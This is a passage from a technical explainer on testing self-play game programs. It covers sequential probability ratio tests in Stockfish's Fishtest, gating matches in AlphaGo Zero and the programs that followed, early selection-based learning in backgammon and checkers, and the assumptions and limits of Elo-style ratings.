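With p0 at 50% and p1 at 55%, the test takes about 530 games on average if either hypothesis is exactly true, while a fixed match with the same error rates needs about 1,080. If the candidate's true win rate is 60%, the test takes only about 200 games on average. The test is slowest when the true win rate is halfway between p0 and p1, as the TalkChess thread *SPRT questions* points out, because the total then drifts in neither direction. In this example, the average at that point is about 860 games, and a single match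 can take much longer.

Leela Zero's developers had a test of this kind. Their code, which the Linux distribution Debian keeps as *SPRT.cpp*, adds a third term for draws and estimates the draw rate from the match.

### Fishtest

Stockfish's developers use the sequential test for almost every change to the chess program. Their testing system, Fishtest, runs the games on volunteers' computers. It has to detect much smaller gains than AlphaGo Zero's gate did. A 55% win rate is a lead of about 35 Elo points, while a good change to Stockfish adds perhaps one or two.

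A change worth 2 Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to 50.29%. Without draws, the standard error of a score after N games is 0.5 / √N, so 0.29 percentage points equals two standard errors when N is about 120,000. Even then, the measured gain would fall short of two standard errors half the time. A fixed match would need about 327,000 games to keep the rates of false acceptance and false rejection at 5% each. A sequential test of 0 against 2 Elo points takes about 160,000 games on average if the change is worth exactly 0 or 2, and about 260,000 if it is worth 1.

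A change must normally pass two tests. In the first, each side has 10 seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. In the second, it has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, since a change can help in fast games and do nothing in slower ones. Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the usual pairs of hypotheses:

| Kind of test | H0 | H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, new idea, short games | 0 | 2 |
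| Stockfish, new idea, long games | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Stockfish, simplification | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| New idea in another top-30 program | 0 | 3 |
| New idea in a top-200 program | 0 | 5 |
| New idea in any other program | 0 | 10 |

Weaker programs can use wider gaps because their developers still find big improvements. The expected number of games is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a test of 0 against 10 needs about a twenty-fifth as many games as a test of 0 against 2, or about 6,400 instead of 160,000.

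Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest measures these gains in "normalized Elo", which scales a gain by how much the results vary. The expected length of a test then depends only on the two hypotheses, not on how often games are drawn or which openings are used. For small gains in games without draws, normalized and ordinary Elo points are the same, so the lengths above carry over. Fishtest uses the games to estimate any quantities that neither hypothesis specifies. It also runs a separate statistical check for volunteers' computers whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

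Treating the running total as a random walk, as the Fishtest documentation does, gives the chance that a new idea passes both tests if it is worth the same in short and long games:

| True gain, in normalised Elo | Passes the short test | Passes the long test | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 99% | 99% |

Stockfish, like AlphaGo Zero, rejects most small gains. Unlike in AlphaGo Zero, though, accepting an equal version has a drawback, because the new code stays in the program and makes it harder to maintain. Stockfish's guide for contributors, *Creating my first test*, states that the aim is to minimise regressions and avoid unnecessary complexity. A change that passes may still be rejected if it adds a lot of code.

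For changes that simplify the code, the guide allows the looser test in the third row of the table, which is meant to reject changes that really weaken the program but does not require a gain in strength. Contributors may also combine two minor adjustments that each narrowly failed and test them together. The limit of two presumably stops people from combining failed changes until something passes by luck.

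In February 2026, a small change to the way Stockfish's search skips unpromising lines passed testing after 89,472 short games and 95,880 long ones, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026). In the short games, the changed version won 23,291, lost 22,895 and drew the rest, a score of 50.2%, which is too small an advantage for anyone to see by watching the games.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) records that a set of adjusted settings for very long games needed only 21,424 and 33,410 games. At the other extreme, a change from August 2026 that makes Stockfish slightly faster by fetching some data from memory earlier took 480,448 short games to pass, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1301* (2026). Its measured gain works out at about 1.4 normalised points, near the midpoint between 0 and 2, where the test is slowest.

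Testing one simplification took even longer, at 517,472 short games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) gives its results as 133,271 wins and 133,575 losses. The simpler version lost 304 more games than it won and still passed, because the test only compared two hypotheses, a loss of 1.75 points and a gain of 0.25. What a pass means therefore depends on the hypotheses being tested.

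Small gains add up if enough of them are real. The Stockfish 19 release announcement reports a lead of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, with more than three times as many game pairs won as lost. Part of the gain comes from a redesigned neural network. A direct match between releases is a better measure than the sum of scores from individual tests, because luck inflates those scores just as it does in a gating match.

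### Draws and unbalanced openings

Draws are the main obstacle to testing strong chess programs, because a drawn game doesn't show which program is stronger. As programs improve, they make fewer losing mistakes and draw more games. Stefan Pohl, who compiles openings for testing chess programs, reports a 1,000-game match from balanced openings in which Stockfish 16 won 64 games against Torch 1, lost 20 and drew 916.

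Suppose a changed program wins 51% of the games that have a winner. It would take about 10,000 such games for that lead to equal two standard errors. That is about 20,000 games in total if half are drawn, and 100,000 if 90% are drawn. If every starting position were a draw with best play and neither player ever made a losing mistake, no number of games would show which was stronger.

The half point in Go's komi prevents draws, but two perfect players who swapped colours after each game would still finish level, because the same colour would always win from a given start.

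Stockfish's testers reduce draws by starting from positions in which White has a clear advantage but not a certain win. The two versions play each opening twice, once with each colour. If White wins both games, the pair is level. If one version wins as White and draws as Black, it wins the pair 1.5 to 0.5. Positions near the boundary between a win and a draw are useful because a slight difference in skill can change the result.

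In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl expected Fishtest's draw rate to fall from around 90% to around 50% when it switched to a set of unbalanced openings. In tests of a later set, described in *UHO 2022 Openings released*, draws fell from about 90% to about 57% and the stronger program's lead grew from 26 Elo points to about 91. Results from unbalanced openings also vary more, so the number of games needed to see the difference falls less than these figures suggest, to about a third by a rough calculation.

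The two games of a pair share an opening, so Fishtest scores them together as one of five results, from two losses to two wins, instead of counting each game separately. In the short test of February's search change, this halved the estimated variance and so the number of games needed for a given precision. Treating all 89,472 games as independent would have counted White's advantage as noise, even though it largely cancels out within each pair.

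If White's advantage is too large, White wins both games and the pair doesn't show which program is stronger. In the 2022 tests, the gap between the programs began to shrink again once fewer than about 45% of games were drawn. A critic in the GitHub discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* argued that one of Fishtest's sets had too many such openings. He played two copies of Stockfish against each other from its first 500 positions, letting one examine twice as many positions per move as the other. The favoured copy won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122. He concluded that about a quarter of the openings were so one-sided that a program could not win the pair even with twice the search, let alone with a change worth 0.5 to 2 Elo points. Another participant replied that he should build a better set and test it against the current one.

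Openings that are too one-sided make tests longer but don't favour either version. The choice of openings can also affect which version wins. The developers who adopted the unbalanced set noted that it would slightly favour changes that do well in sharp positions, where one mistake can decide the game. A change that helps only in quiet positions might do worse on Fishtest than it would from the normal starting position, however many games it plays.

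## Learning by selection alone and learning without it

Stockfish's developers write each change to the program and use match results only to decide whether to keep it. This is selection, which means choosing between finished players by their results. AlphaGo Zero also uses results for learning. After each game, training uses the result to correct the network's estimates for the positions in that game. Some self-play programs have improved by selection alone. Others have improved with no selection during training, so recognising a stronger successor is not always necessary for improvement.

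### Backgammon by selection alone

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained neural networks to play backgammon, a racing game played with dice. The resulting program, TD-Gammon, became one of the best players in the world. It learned by playing against itself, using temporal-difference learning. After each move, this method shifts the network's previous estimate of the result towards its new one, and at the end of the game it shifts the last estimate towards the actual result.

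Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, suspected that TD-Gammon owed more to self-play and to the nature of backgammon than to the learning method. They removed the learning method and kept only matches between a champion and a challenger. Their network has 3,980 adjustable numbers, or weights, and gives every position a score. The program looks one move ahead and plays the move that leads to the highest score. Pollack and Blair set all the weights to zero and repeated three steps:

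1. Make a challenger by adding a small random amount to each of the champion's weights.
2. Play the challenger against the champion.
3. If the challenger wins enough games, change the champion.

At first, a challenger that won more than half of its games became the champion. The players improved quickly and then "sank into mediocrity". Pollack and Blair blamed lucky challengers and named the problem after Buster Douglas, a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months in 1990.

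They made two changes. The games now came in pairs with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed, so that two identical players would always win one game each. And a winning challenger no longer replaced the champion but only pulled it a little way:

new champion = 0.95 × old champion + 0.05 × challenger

They also made the match harder to win as training went on. If the games were independent, challengers of different strengths would pass this often:

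| Wins required | True win rate 45% | True win rate 50% | True win rate 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4, at the start | 24% | 31% | 39% |
| 5 of 6, after 10,000 generations | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| 7 of 8, after 70,000 generations | 1.8% | 3.5% | 6.3% |

Lucky passes were probably rarer than this, because similar players tend to split a pair of games with the same dice. Even so, the test was far noisier than AlphaGo Zero's 400-game match. It worked because each pass moved the champion only a twentieth of the way toward the challenger, so one lucky challenger did little harm, and over thousands of generations better challengers passed more often than worse ones.

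After 100,000 generations, Pollack and Blair's champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on experts' preferences. The best player from any of their runs won about 45%. Ten years later, Mahoney proposed much the same contest between a program and its altered copies for chess, but worried that most copies would be worse than their parent. In Pollack and Blair's runs, challengers succeeded more often as the champion improved, although the two had expected the opposite. Small changes to a good player mostly produce players that choose the same moves, and a few different choices can be enough to win. Some of the extra successes may have been luck, since a few games can hardly show which of two mature players is stronger.

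The result depended on when the match became harder. When Pollack and Blair trained ten more players with the same settings, only one was competitive, apparently because the match became harder before challengers were passing often enough. They then trained another ten, making the match harder only when more than 15% of recent challengers had passed, and all ten became competitive.

Another experiment tested whether the opponent had to be the champion. The champion and the challenger each played the same fixed opponent with the same dice, and the champion's weights moved only if the champion lost every game and the challenger won every game. Progress was fast at first and then slowed with a weak opponent, but was slow at first with a strong one because neither player won often. Progress was best when the current champion was the opponent, which kept the chance of winning near one half.

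Pollack and Blair concluded that they had roughly matched Tesauro's 1992 networks without his learning method. Tesauro disagreed in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (Tesauro, 1998). He tested his old networks against Pubeval, and the one with almost the same design as Pollack and Blair's won 56% of its games. He estimated the difference between the two at 400 to 550 rating points, roughly the gap between an average human player and a world-class one. According to Pollack and Blair, Tesauro's network had needed about 100,000 training games. Their own method ran for 100,000 generations of at least two games each.

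Tesauro suspected that selection had found only a simple strategy that scores each feature of the board separately, adds up the scores and ignores how the features interact. When he repeated the experiment, his best player won 41% of its games against Pubeval, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. With such small weights, a network of this kind can do little more than add up separate scores.

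Selection also gets much less information from each game than temporal-difference learning does. A match produces one yes-or-no result for a random change to all 3,980 weights, while temporal-difference learning computes an error after every move and the direction to adjust each weight to reduce it. Selection alone turned an untrained network into a fair player, but temporal-difference learning produced a clearly better player from a nearly identical network.

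### Samuel's Alpha and Beta

Arthur Samuel, also at IBM, had combined learning and selection nearly four decades earlier in a checkers (draughts) program he described in 1959. The program scored a position by adding up 16 weighted features, which it chose from a list of 38, and a fixed term for having more pieces than the opponent. For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game.

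Alpha learned by comparing the score it had given a position on its previous move with the score it now got by searching several moves further. If the new score was higher, the old one had presumably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. Samuel saw that this was circular, because the only measure of a good position was the formula he was trying to improve. But he argued that even a crude formula becomes more reliable a few moves later, when the captures have happened and the difference in pieces is plain. The fixed term for pieces also kept the program from drifting towards a goal unrelated to winning.

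The game's result affected learning mainly through selection. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the program stopped the game, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Beta won or was ahead, Alpha received a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a change intended to get Alpha learning in a better direction.

In the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. By the end the program was a better-than-average player, but its learning was erratic. Beta copied Alpha after a single win, a test that Alpha would pass half the time if the two were equally strong. Alpha also kept changing its weights during the game, so it could build up an advantage, make its weights worse, and still win. Beta would then copy the worse weights instead of the ones that had earned the advantage. AlphaGo Zero avoids this by testing a saved checkpoint that does not change during the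 match.

Samuel therefore required Alpha to win a majority of several games before Beta copied it. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and learning was much steadier. The stricter rule may have helped, but Samuel had also made the learning more cautious, and a programming error had switched off the copying for part of the series. Alpha's better score is also weak evidence, because a Beta that copies Alpha less often is an easier opponent.

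### AlphaZero drops the match

AlphaGo Zero learned from its self-play games and used gating matches to select the network that would generate the next ones. AlphaZero also learned from self-play, but Silver and colleagues describe it as "omitting the evaluation step and the selection of best player". A new network therefore generated the next games even if it was weaker than the previous one.

AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, winning 31–19 with White and 29–21 with Black. The same method, which had no gate, also worked in chess and shogi. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo, the computer shogi champion at the time.

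AlphaZero becomes stronger during training without ever choosing a more capable successor. This contradicts the sceptical argument's premise that a system must make such a choice to improve itself, even if one could reply that AlphaZero's improvement is therefore not deliberate. The program still needs the rules of the game to establish who won each training game.

The 60–40 score does not show that removing the gate helped. With only 100 games, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 69%, and the two programs differed in many other ways. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, list some of the differences, and Silver and colleagues describe others:

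| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 55% win rate | None |
| Simulations per self-play move | 1,600 | 800 |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Size of each adjustment (learning rate) | Standard | Twice as large |
| Hardware for training the network | 64 graphics processors | 64 of Google's TPU chips |
| Rotated and reflected positions | Used in training and search | Not used |
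| Search settings | Tuned automatically for Go | Mostly the same for all games |

Both programs trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero used batches twice as large, so it learned from twice as many positions. Halving the search also let it play more games with the same amount of computing, though each search was weaker. AlphaGo Zero, however, got eight training examples from each position by rotating and reflecting it, and AlphaZero did not. Nobody can tell from one match how much each difference contributed. AlphaZero did not play the stronger version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days, but its success does show that a program can reach this level without a gate.

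### What other projects found

Facebook's ELF OpenGo followed AlphaZero closely and had no gate. It ran on 2,000 graphics processors for about 16 days, played about 20 million games against itself and became superhuman after nine days. But its strength against other networks kept rising and falling, even after the researchers made the training adjustments smaller. When Tian and colleagues compared networks from the whole run with one another, they found a clear decline between steps 300,000 and 400,000 that did not appear in ratings based only on matches between successive networks.

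ELF OpenGo's developers trained it without selection, but they used matches to choose which network to release. They picked the one from step 1.29 million of 1.5 million. The last network would probably have made a weaker program.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trained SAI, a Go program built from Leela Zero's code, twice on a 9-by-9 board. The first run had no gate, so after each network had played about 2,000 games, a newly trained one replaced it automatically. The strength of the run's 690 networks swung widely, with occasional large drops that disappeared almost at once, and the researchers thought the missing gate might be the cause. Bad luck in the rating games probably does not explain the large drops, because the researchers rated about 1,000 networks from some 13,000 pairings of at least 30 games each, or nearly 800 games per network.

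In the second run, Morandin and colleagues tried what they called "weak gating". They saved ten networks during each round of training, played each against the current network, and promoted the one that did best. One of the ten always replaced the current network, with no minimum standard to meet. The short-term swings were smaller and early progress was slightly slower, but they could not tell whether the program learned better overall. The second run also used a much larger network and different search settings. It still lost some progress around the 200th round, possibly because they had updated the software partway through.

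Comparisons between projects are even harder to interpret, because the projects differed so much in computing power, network size and training time that their final strength shows very little about gating. An early ELF OpenGo network beat Leela Zero, which had a gate, by 980 games to 18. Tian and colleagues had trained that network with a mixture of AlphaGo Zero's and AlphaZero's methods, and their final network, trained without a gate, was about 150 Elo points stronger than the early one. Wu reports that KataGo, which had a gate, then overtook ELF OpenGo's final network with about a fiftieth of the computing, but he attributes the saving to many improvements in the network and the training, not to the gate. Three other open-source Go programs, Minigo, PhoenixGo and AQ, reached about the same level as Leela Zero.

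A fair test would train the same program several times with a gate and several times without one, and change nothing else. West and colleagues came close when they trained some of their Racing Kings programs with a gate and some without. But they were studying whether it helps to learn the end of the game first, and they compared the programs only on that. Some of the programs without a gate lost skill partway through training, but West and colleagues suspected that the changes they were making to the lessons were the cause.

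Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2019), in *Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General*, tested three gates while training a program to play Othello on a 6-by-6 board. A new network had to win at least 50%, 60% or 70% of 40 games against the old one. The program reached its highest rating with the 60% gate and learned most slowly with the 70% gate. If draws are ignored, a new network equal to the old one passes these gates 56%, 13% and 0.8% of the time. Even a network with a true win rate of 60% passes the strictest gate only about one time in eight. These odds fit the slow learning with the 70% gate, but the researchers ran each setting only once and never trained without a gate.

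The effect of failing a gating match also depends on what happens to the rejected network. AlphaGo Zero keeps training it, but in the procedure described in *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (Wang, Preuss and Plaat, 2020), each round of training starts from the last accepted network, so a rejected network's learning is lost. If the Othello program worked this way, a strict gate would have discarded many small gains, not just delayed them.

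### Why training can improve without a gate

AlphaZero's latest network can keep improving because its training targets are usually better than its own first guesses. The targets for moves come from the search. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the search added about 200 Elo points even to their final network, so search was still finding moves that the network alone would have missed. The search must be large enough, because Wu explains that a small one mostly repeats the network's preferences and gives it little to learn. KataGo therefore learns moves only from full searches, which it runs on a quarter of its turns. Quick searches on the other turns let it finish more games, each of which gives it another result to learn from.

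For the value estimate, the correction comes from the results. Training reduces (z − v)², the squared gap between result and estimate. For any kind of position, the average of this gap can be written as

average of (z − v)² = variance of z + (average z − v)²

Only the last part depends on v, and it is smallest when v equals the average result. Suppose a bad update makes the network rate a type of position at −0.4, although the player to move wins 80% of games from there. The average result is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training pushes v up towards 0.6 without anyone having to notice the mistake or reject the network that made it.

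Training on a large store of recent games also limits the damage from one bad network. ELF OpenGo played about 13 games for every training step and learned from its latest 500,000 games. A bad network that lasted for 1,000 steps would have supplied about 13,000 of them, or less than 3%. SAI learned only from the games of its last 4 to 20 networks, so one bad network could have supplied between 5% and 25% of them. This may be one reason its strength fluctuated so much, though it also recovered quickly.

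None of this guarantees that every step improves the network. An adjustment that improves it on the positions in one batch can make it worse on others, because it uses the same weights for all positions. The network also learns the average result between players like itself, so if both sides keep missing the same winning reply, the results will not show that the reply wins. Training can correct a mistake only if the positions where it matters come up.

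Early in ELF OpenGo's training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the resigned games counted as wins for White. Training on these results reinforced the network's bias. The researchers corrected this by training on equal numbers of Black and White wins. A gating match might not have caught the problem, because the old and new networks could share the same bias and would each play both colours.

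### What a gate is worth

A gate keeps most weak networks from generating the games that later networks learn from, although training still produces weak networks. This matters most when each network supplies a large share of the training data, as in SAI, or when a project plays few games and its updates are erratic. Wang, Preuss and Plaat kept a gate in their experiments on small board games, after AlphaZero had dropped it, to make sure they could "safely recognize improvements". DeepMind probably needed a gate less because it had 5,000 chips generating games.

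A gate can also test for something that training does not directly reward. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes a Go program that learns to win by as many points as possible, but its gate counts only wins. A network that scored heavily in some games but lost more often would fail the gate. Without it, the researchers would have needed another way to check that playing for points still won games.

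Gating matches also record progress, but a project can keep such a record without letting the results control training. The Go program in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) keeps a pool of its earlier networks and records the latest network's last ten results against each of them. Ten games are a rough measure against any one opponent, since the win rate between equal players would typically be off by about 16 percentage points. Scores against many old networks could still reveal a general decline, and the latest network could play the next training games before the results were known.

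How much a gate slows training depends on how many games it takes relative to self-play. The program in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* played 400 gating games for every 2,000 self-play games, or 20%, while the figure for AlphaGo Zero was about 6%. In the Othello experiments, each round had 50 self-play games. Raising the number of gating games from 20 to 100 lengthened the whole run from 33.5 to 57.4 hours, and Wang and colleagues saw no significant gain in strength. They suggested playing fewer games and setting a slightly higher threshold, which would save time but reject more small improvements.

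## Elo-style ratings and what they assume

Matches between old and new networks produce many separate scores. One network might win 57% of its games against its predecessor, another might win 70% against a version a week older, and many pairs never play each other. Elo ratings summarise these results as one number per player. Arpad Elo designed the system for chess players, and developers now use it, or close variants of it, for Go programs and language models.

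### The formula

If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the model predicts A's average score against B as

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Only the difference between the ratings matters:

| Lead in points | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 35 | 55% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

If E is the stronger player's expected score, the odds E / (1 − E) multiply by ten for every 400 points of lead, so a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1 and an 800-point lead gives 100 to 1. Conversely, a score of E implies a lead of 400 × log10(E / (1 − E)) points. For the 55% threshold in AlphaGo Zero's gate, this is 400 × log10(0.55 / 0.45), or about 35 points. In games with draws, the lead does not determine how often the stronger player wins. A score of 55% over 100 games could come from 55 wins and 45 losses,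 or from 10 wins and 90 draws.

In the AlphaGo Zero preprint, Silver and colleagues write the Elo formula with the natural exponential, exp, instead of a power of ten, but keep the 400. Written this way, the formula gives a player with a 200-point lead an expected score of 62%. The caption to their chart of final ratings gives 75%, which fits base ten, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

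### Fitting the ratings

Chess federations usually adjust ratings as results come in. After one game with result S, A's rating becomes

new R_A = R_A + K × (S − E_A)

and B's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The constant K controls how far one game can move a rating. Suppose K is 20, A has 1,600 points and B has 1,400, so A's expected score is 0.76. If A wins, A gains 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 points. If A loses, A drops 15.2. If A really does score 76% against B, the gains and losses cancel out on average. If A does better than that, A's rating climbs until the prediction catches up.

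Ratings of this kind keep fluctuating even when the players' strength stays the same. With K at 20, the rating gap between two equally strong players who play only each other is typically about 60 points. A smaller K reduces the fluctuation, but the ratings then take longer to follow a real change in strength.

It makes sense to keep updating people's ratings because their skill changes, but a saved network stays the same, so its developer can wait for all the games to finish and then fit every rating at once, choosing the ratings that make the actual results most probable. This fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which each player has a strength γ and player i beats player j with probability γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j). Setting γ = 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating, turns this into Elo's formula. Finding the best ratings is then a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no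 results.

The two procedures are closely related. The logarithm of the probability of one result is S log E + (1 − S) log(1 − E), and its slope with respect to R_A is a constant times (S − E). The update after each game is therefore a small step uphill towards the best fit. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) uses this link to study where Elo ratings end up. At the best fit the slopes add up to zero, so every player's expected total score equals their actual total.

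A player that has won every game has no best-fitting rating, because a higher rating always fits the results better. Silver and colleagues used a program called BayesElo, which avoids this by combining the results with a prior assumption that very large rating gaps are unlikely. It also gives a margin of error. Johns Hopkins APL's *Ranking Protocol*, for a contest in a chess variant with hidden pieces, subtracts a fifth of that margin from each program's rating. The shrinking margin alone raises a program's published rating by about 20 points between its 10th and 100th games.

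A match measures the rating gap between two players most precisely when they are close in strength. After 400 games without draws, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 17 Elo points if the players are equal, 40 if one of them wins 95% of the games, and 87 if one wins 99%.

### Checking a rating against a match

Silver and colleagues rated the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858. The 327-point gap predicts a score of 87%. AlphaGo Zero won a separate 100-game match between the two by 89 to 11, which is well within chance variation for a true win rate of 87%. The formula with exp would have predicted 69%, and a player with that win rate would almost never win 89 games out of 100.

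The ratings came from a tournament with five seconds a move, while each side had two hours per game in the match. The agreement suggests that the gap did not depend much on thinking time. The agreement is a weaker test of the rating model, because the two programs also played each other in the tournament, and those games probably had a large effect on their rating gap. Predicting the score between two players that had never played each other would be a harder test.

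AlphaGo Lee had a rating of 3,739, which was 1,119 points below Master. It should win about one game in 630 against Master, so measuring the gap directly would take a very long tournament. Its 0–100 loss to the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero also leaves the size of the gap uncertain. The result fits a 700-point lead, which would produce a clean sweep about one time in six, but it also fits a lead of 2,000 points.

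### Anchoring the scale

Adding 1,000 points to every rating leaves the predictions unchanged. Arena, which ranks language models, multiplies its fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, and describes this as "purely cosmetic". Because the offset is arbitrary, nobody can compare ratings from two separate pools unless some players belong to both. The developer uses these shared players as anchors, fixing their ratings in advance and fitting the others around them.

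DeepMind gave AlphaGo Fan and three older Go programs, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo, the ratings from its earlier work. It also included the results of AlphaGo Fan against Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee against Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues write that without these games against humans, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

They do not explain the bias. One plausible reason is that a new network plays mostly like its predecessor but looks slightly further ahead, so it may be unusually good at exploiting its predecessor's mistakes. Suppose each of 20 successive versions beats the one before it by 60% to 40%, a gap of 70 points, but only half of each gain carries over to other opponents. The self-play rating would rise by about 1,400 points, while the rating against other opponents would rise by about 700.

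Ten games against humans correct this only roughly. A 4–1 result corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points, but with only five games, AlphaGo Lee could plausibly have been anywhere from about 90 points weaker than Lee Sedol to 570 points stronger.

Leela Zero's rating scale came from matches between its own networks. In the *Leela Zero progress thread* on a Go forum, its self-play rating approached 12,000 and later reached 13,400. When someone asked how that compared with the AlphaGo programs, the poster mark5000 guessed from the number of self-play games each project had needed that Leela Zero was near AlphaGo Master, which DeepMind had rated at 4,858. If the two ratings were on the same scale, the Elo formula would predict about one win for Master in 2 × 10^21 games. Another poster asked whether anyone had recalculated AlphaGo's ratings on Leela Zero's scale. That would have required games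 between the programs or against common opponents.

### When the gaps do not add up

Even within one pool, giving each player a single rating assumes additivity. If A leads B by 35 points and B leads C by 14, then A must lead C by 49. This is a stronger assumption than transitivity, which requires only that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that is transitive but far from additive. A beats B in 55% of games, B beats C in 52%, and A beats C in 90%. From the first two results, the Elo model predicts that A will beat C in 57% of games, which corresponds to a lead of 49 points. The actual 90% corresponds to a lead of 382 points.

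The ratings in this example depend on who plays whom. If different pairs of players meet, and those that do meet play equally often, the best fit gives these leads:

| Pairs that play | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 35 | 14 | 49 |
| A–C and B–C | 368 | 14 | 382 |
| A–B and A–C | 35 | 347 | 382 |
| All three | 122 | 99 | 221 |

Each player plays the same way in all of these rows. Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever the true win rates are not additive, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Playing more games does not remove the difference, because the estimates settle around the final ratings for the schedule used.

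When additivity fails, Elo can also rank players in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a family of three-player games in which player 1 narrowly beats both the others and player 2 easily beats player 3. If player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent, player 2 wins 90% against player 3, and every pair plays 100 games, then player 1 wins 110 games in total and player 2 wins 135. The fitted ratings have to match these totals, so they put player 2 about 63 points ahead and predict that player 1 will usually lose to player 2, although player 1 wins 55% of their games.

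Which of the two is stronger depends on the purpose. Player 1 would win a long match between them, but player 2 would finish ahead in a round-robin tournament. A gating match compares only the champion and the candidate, so it can rank the two networks differently from a rating list, even with unlimited games.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, u and v. The probability that player i beats player j then depends on

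u_i v_j − v_i u_j = v_i v_j × (u_i / v_i − u_j / v_j)

When the players have a consistent order and every v is positive, u / v gives that order, and v controls how strongly a difference in strength affects the results. If v is 1 for everyone, the model reduces to Elo's. In the example, player 1 gets a high u / v and a small v because its games stay close whoever the opponent is. With three players, two numbers per player can reproduce any set of win rates exactly, so the example is not evidence that the method works. But the researchers also tested it on results from real games, including chess and StarCraft II, and it predicted them better than Elo did.

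Cyclic results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are a more serious problem because no ranking can fit all three results.

### Near-copies in the pool

Adding near-copies of existing players can also change the ratings. In Lanctot and colleagues' example, the fit with one copy of each player predicts that A will beat C in 78% of games. With ten copies of B in the pool, they report, the prediction falls to 63%, although A still wins 90% of its games against C. Most games now involve a B, so the fit becomes more accurate for those games and less accurate for the single pairing of A and C. With enough copies, the prediction would fall towards 57%.

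Adding near-copies of a player can also change the order of the ratings. In the example with player 2's crushing win, each extra copy of player 3 gives player 2 more easy wins and widens its lead over player 1. If there are several copies of player 2 instead, player 1 scores 55% against each of them, while they mostly play one another and score 50% in those games. Player 1 is ahead once there are seven copies of player 2.

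If a rating pool contains only checkpoints from one training run, most of its players are near-copies of each other. Their ratings may accurately measure the small differences in strength between neighbouring networks and still mispredict how the last network would do against a differently trained program. Testing checkpoints against a few outside programs as well, as DeepMind did for AlphaGo Zero, makes this error easier to notice.

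### Ranking by votes or by game theory

Lanctot and colleagues treat rating as an election. Each game or task is a voter that prefers one player to another, and a voting rule combines the preferences. The rule they favour, maximal lotteries, starts from a table of each player's wins minus losses against every other player. It selects a player, or a random mixture of players, that no other choice beats on average. These winners are ranked first, and the procedure repeats with the remaining players. A player that beats each of the others more often than not comes first, as player 1 would in Bertrand and colleagues' example. Adding near-copies of a player does not change the outcome for the others.

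This ranking gives no expected scores. A player that wins 51% of its games against every opponent would come first in its pool, and so would one that wins 90%. Luck can also change the order when a lead is narrow, like player 1's 55% here.

An earlier method, Nash averaging, rates each player by its results against the mix of opponents that an ideal player of the rating game would choose. Adding copies of a player doesn't affect these ratings either. Lanctot and colleagues object that the method can ignore most of the available tasks and that its ratings can change a lot when players enter or leave the pool.

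*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) studies α-Rank, a ranking method that also works for games with more than two players or games where the players' gains don't add up to a fixed total. α-Rank models a population that keeps switching from one strategy to another that does better against the current one, and ranks strategies by how much of the time the population spends on each. In its strictest form, only which strategy does better in each comparison matters, so a 51% win rate has the same effect as a 90% one. The researchers show that the number of games needed to identify the better strategy in every comparison grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap, much as in Stockfish's tests, so the method needs many games to rank a series of nearly equal checkpoints.

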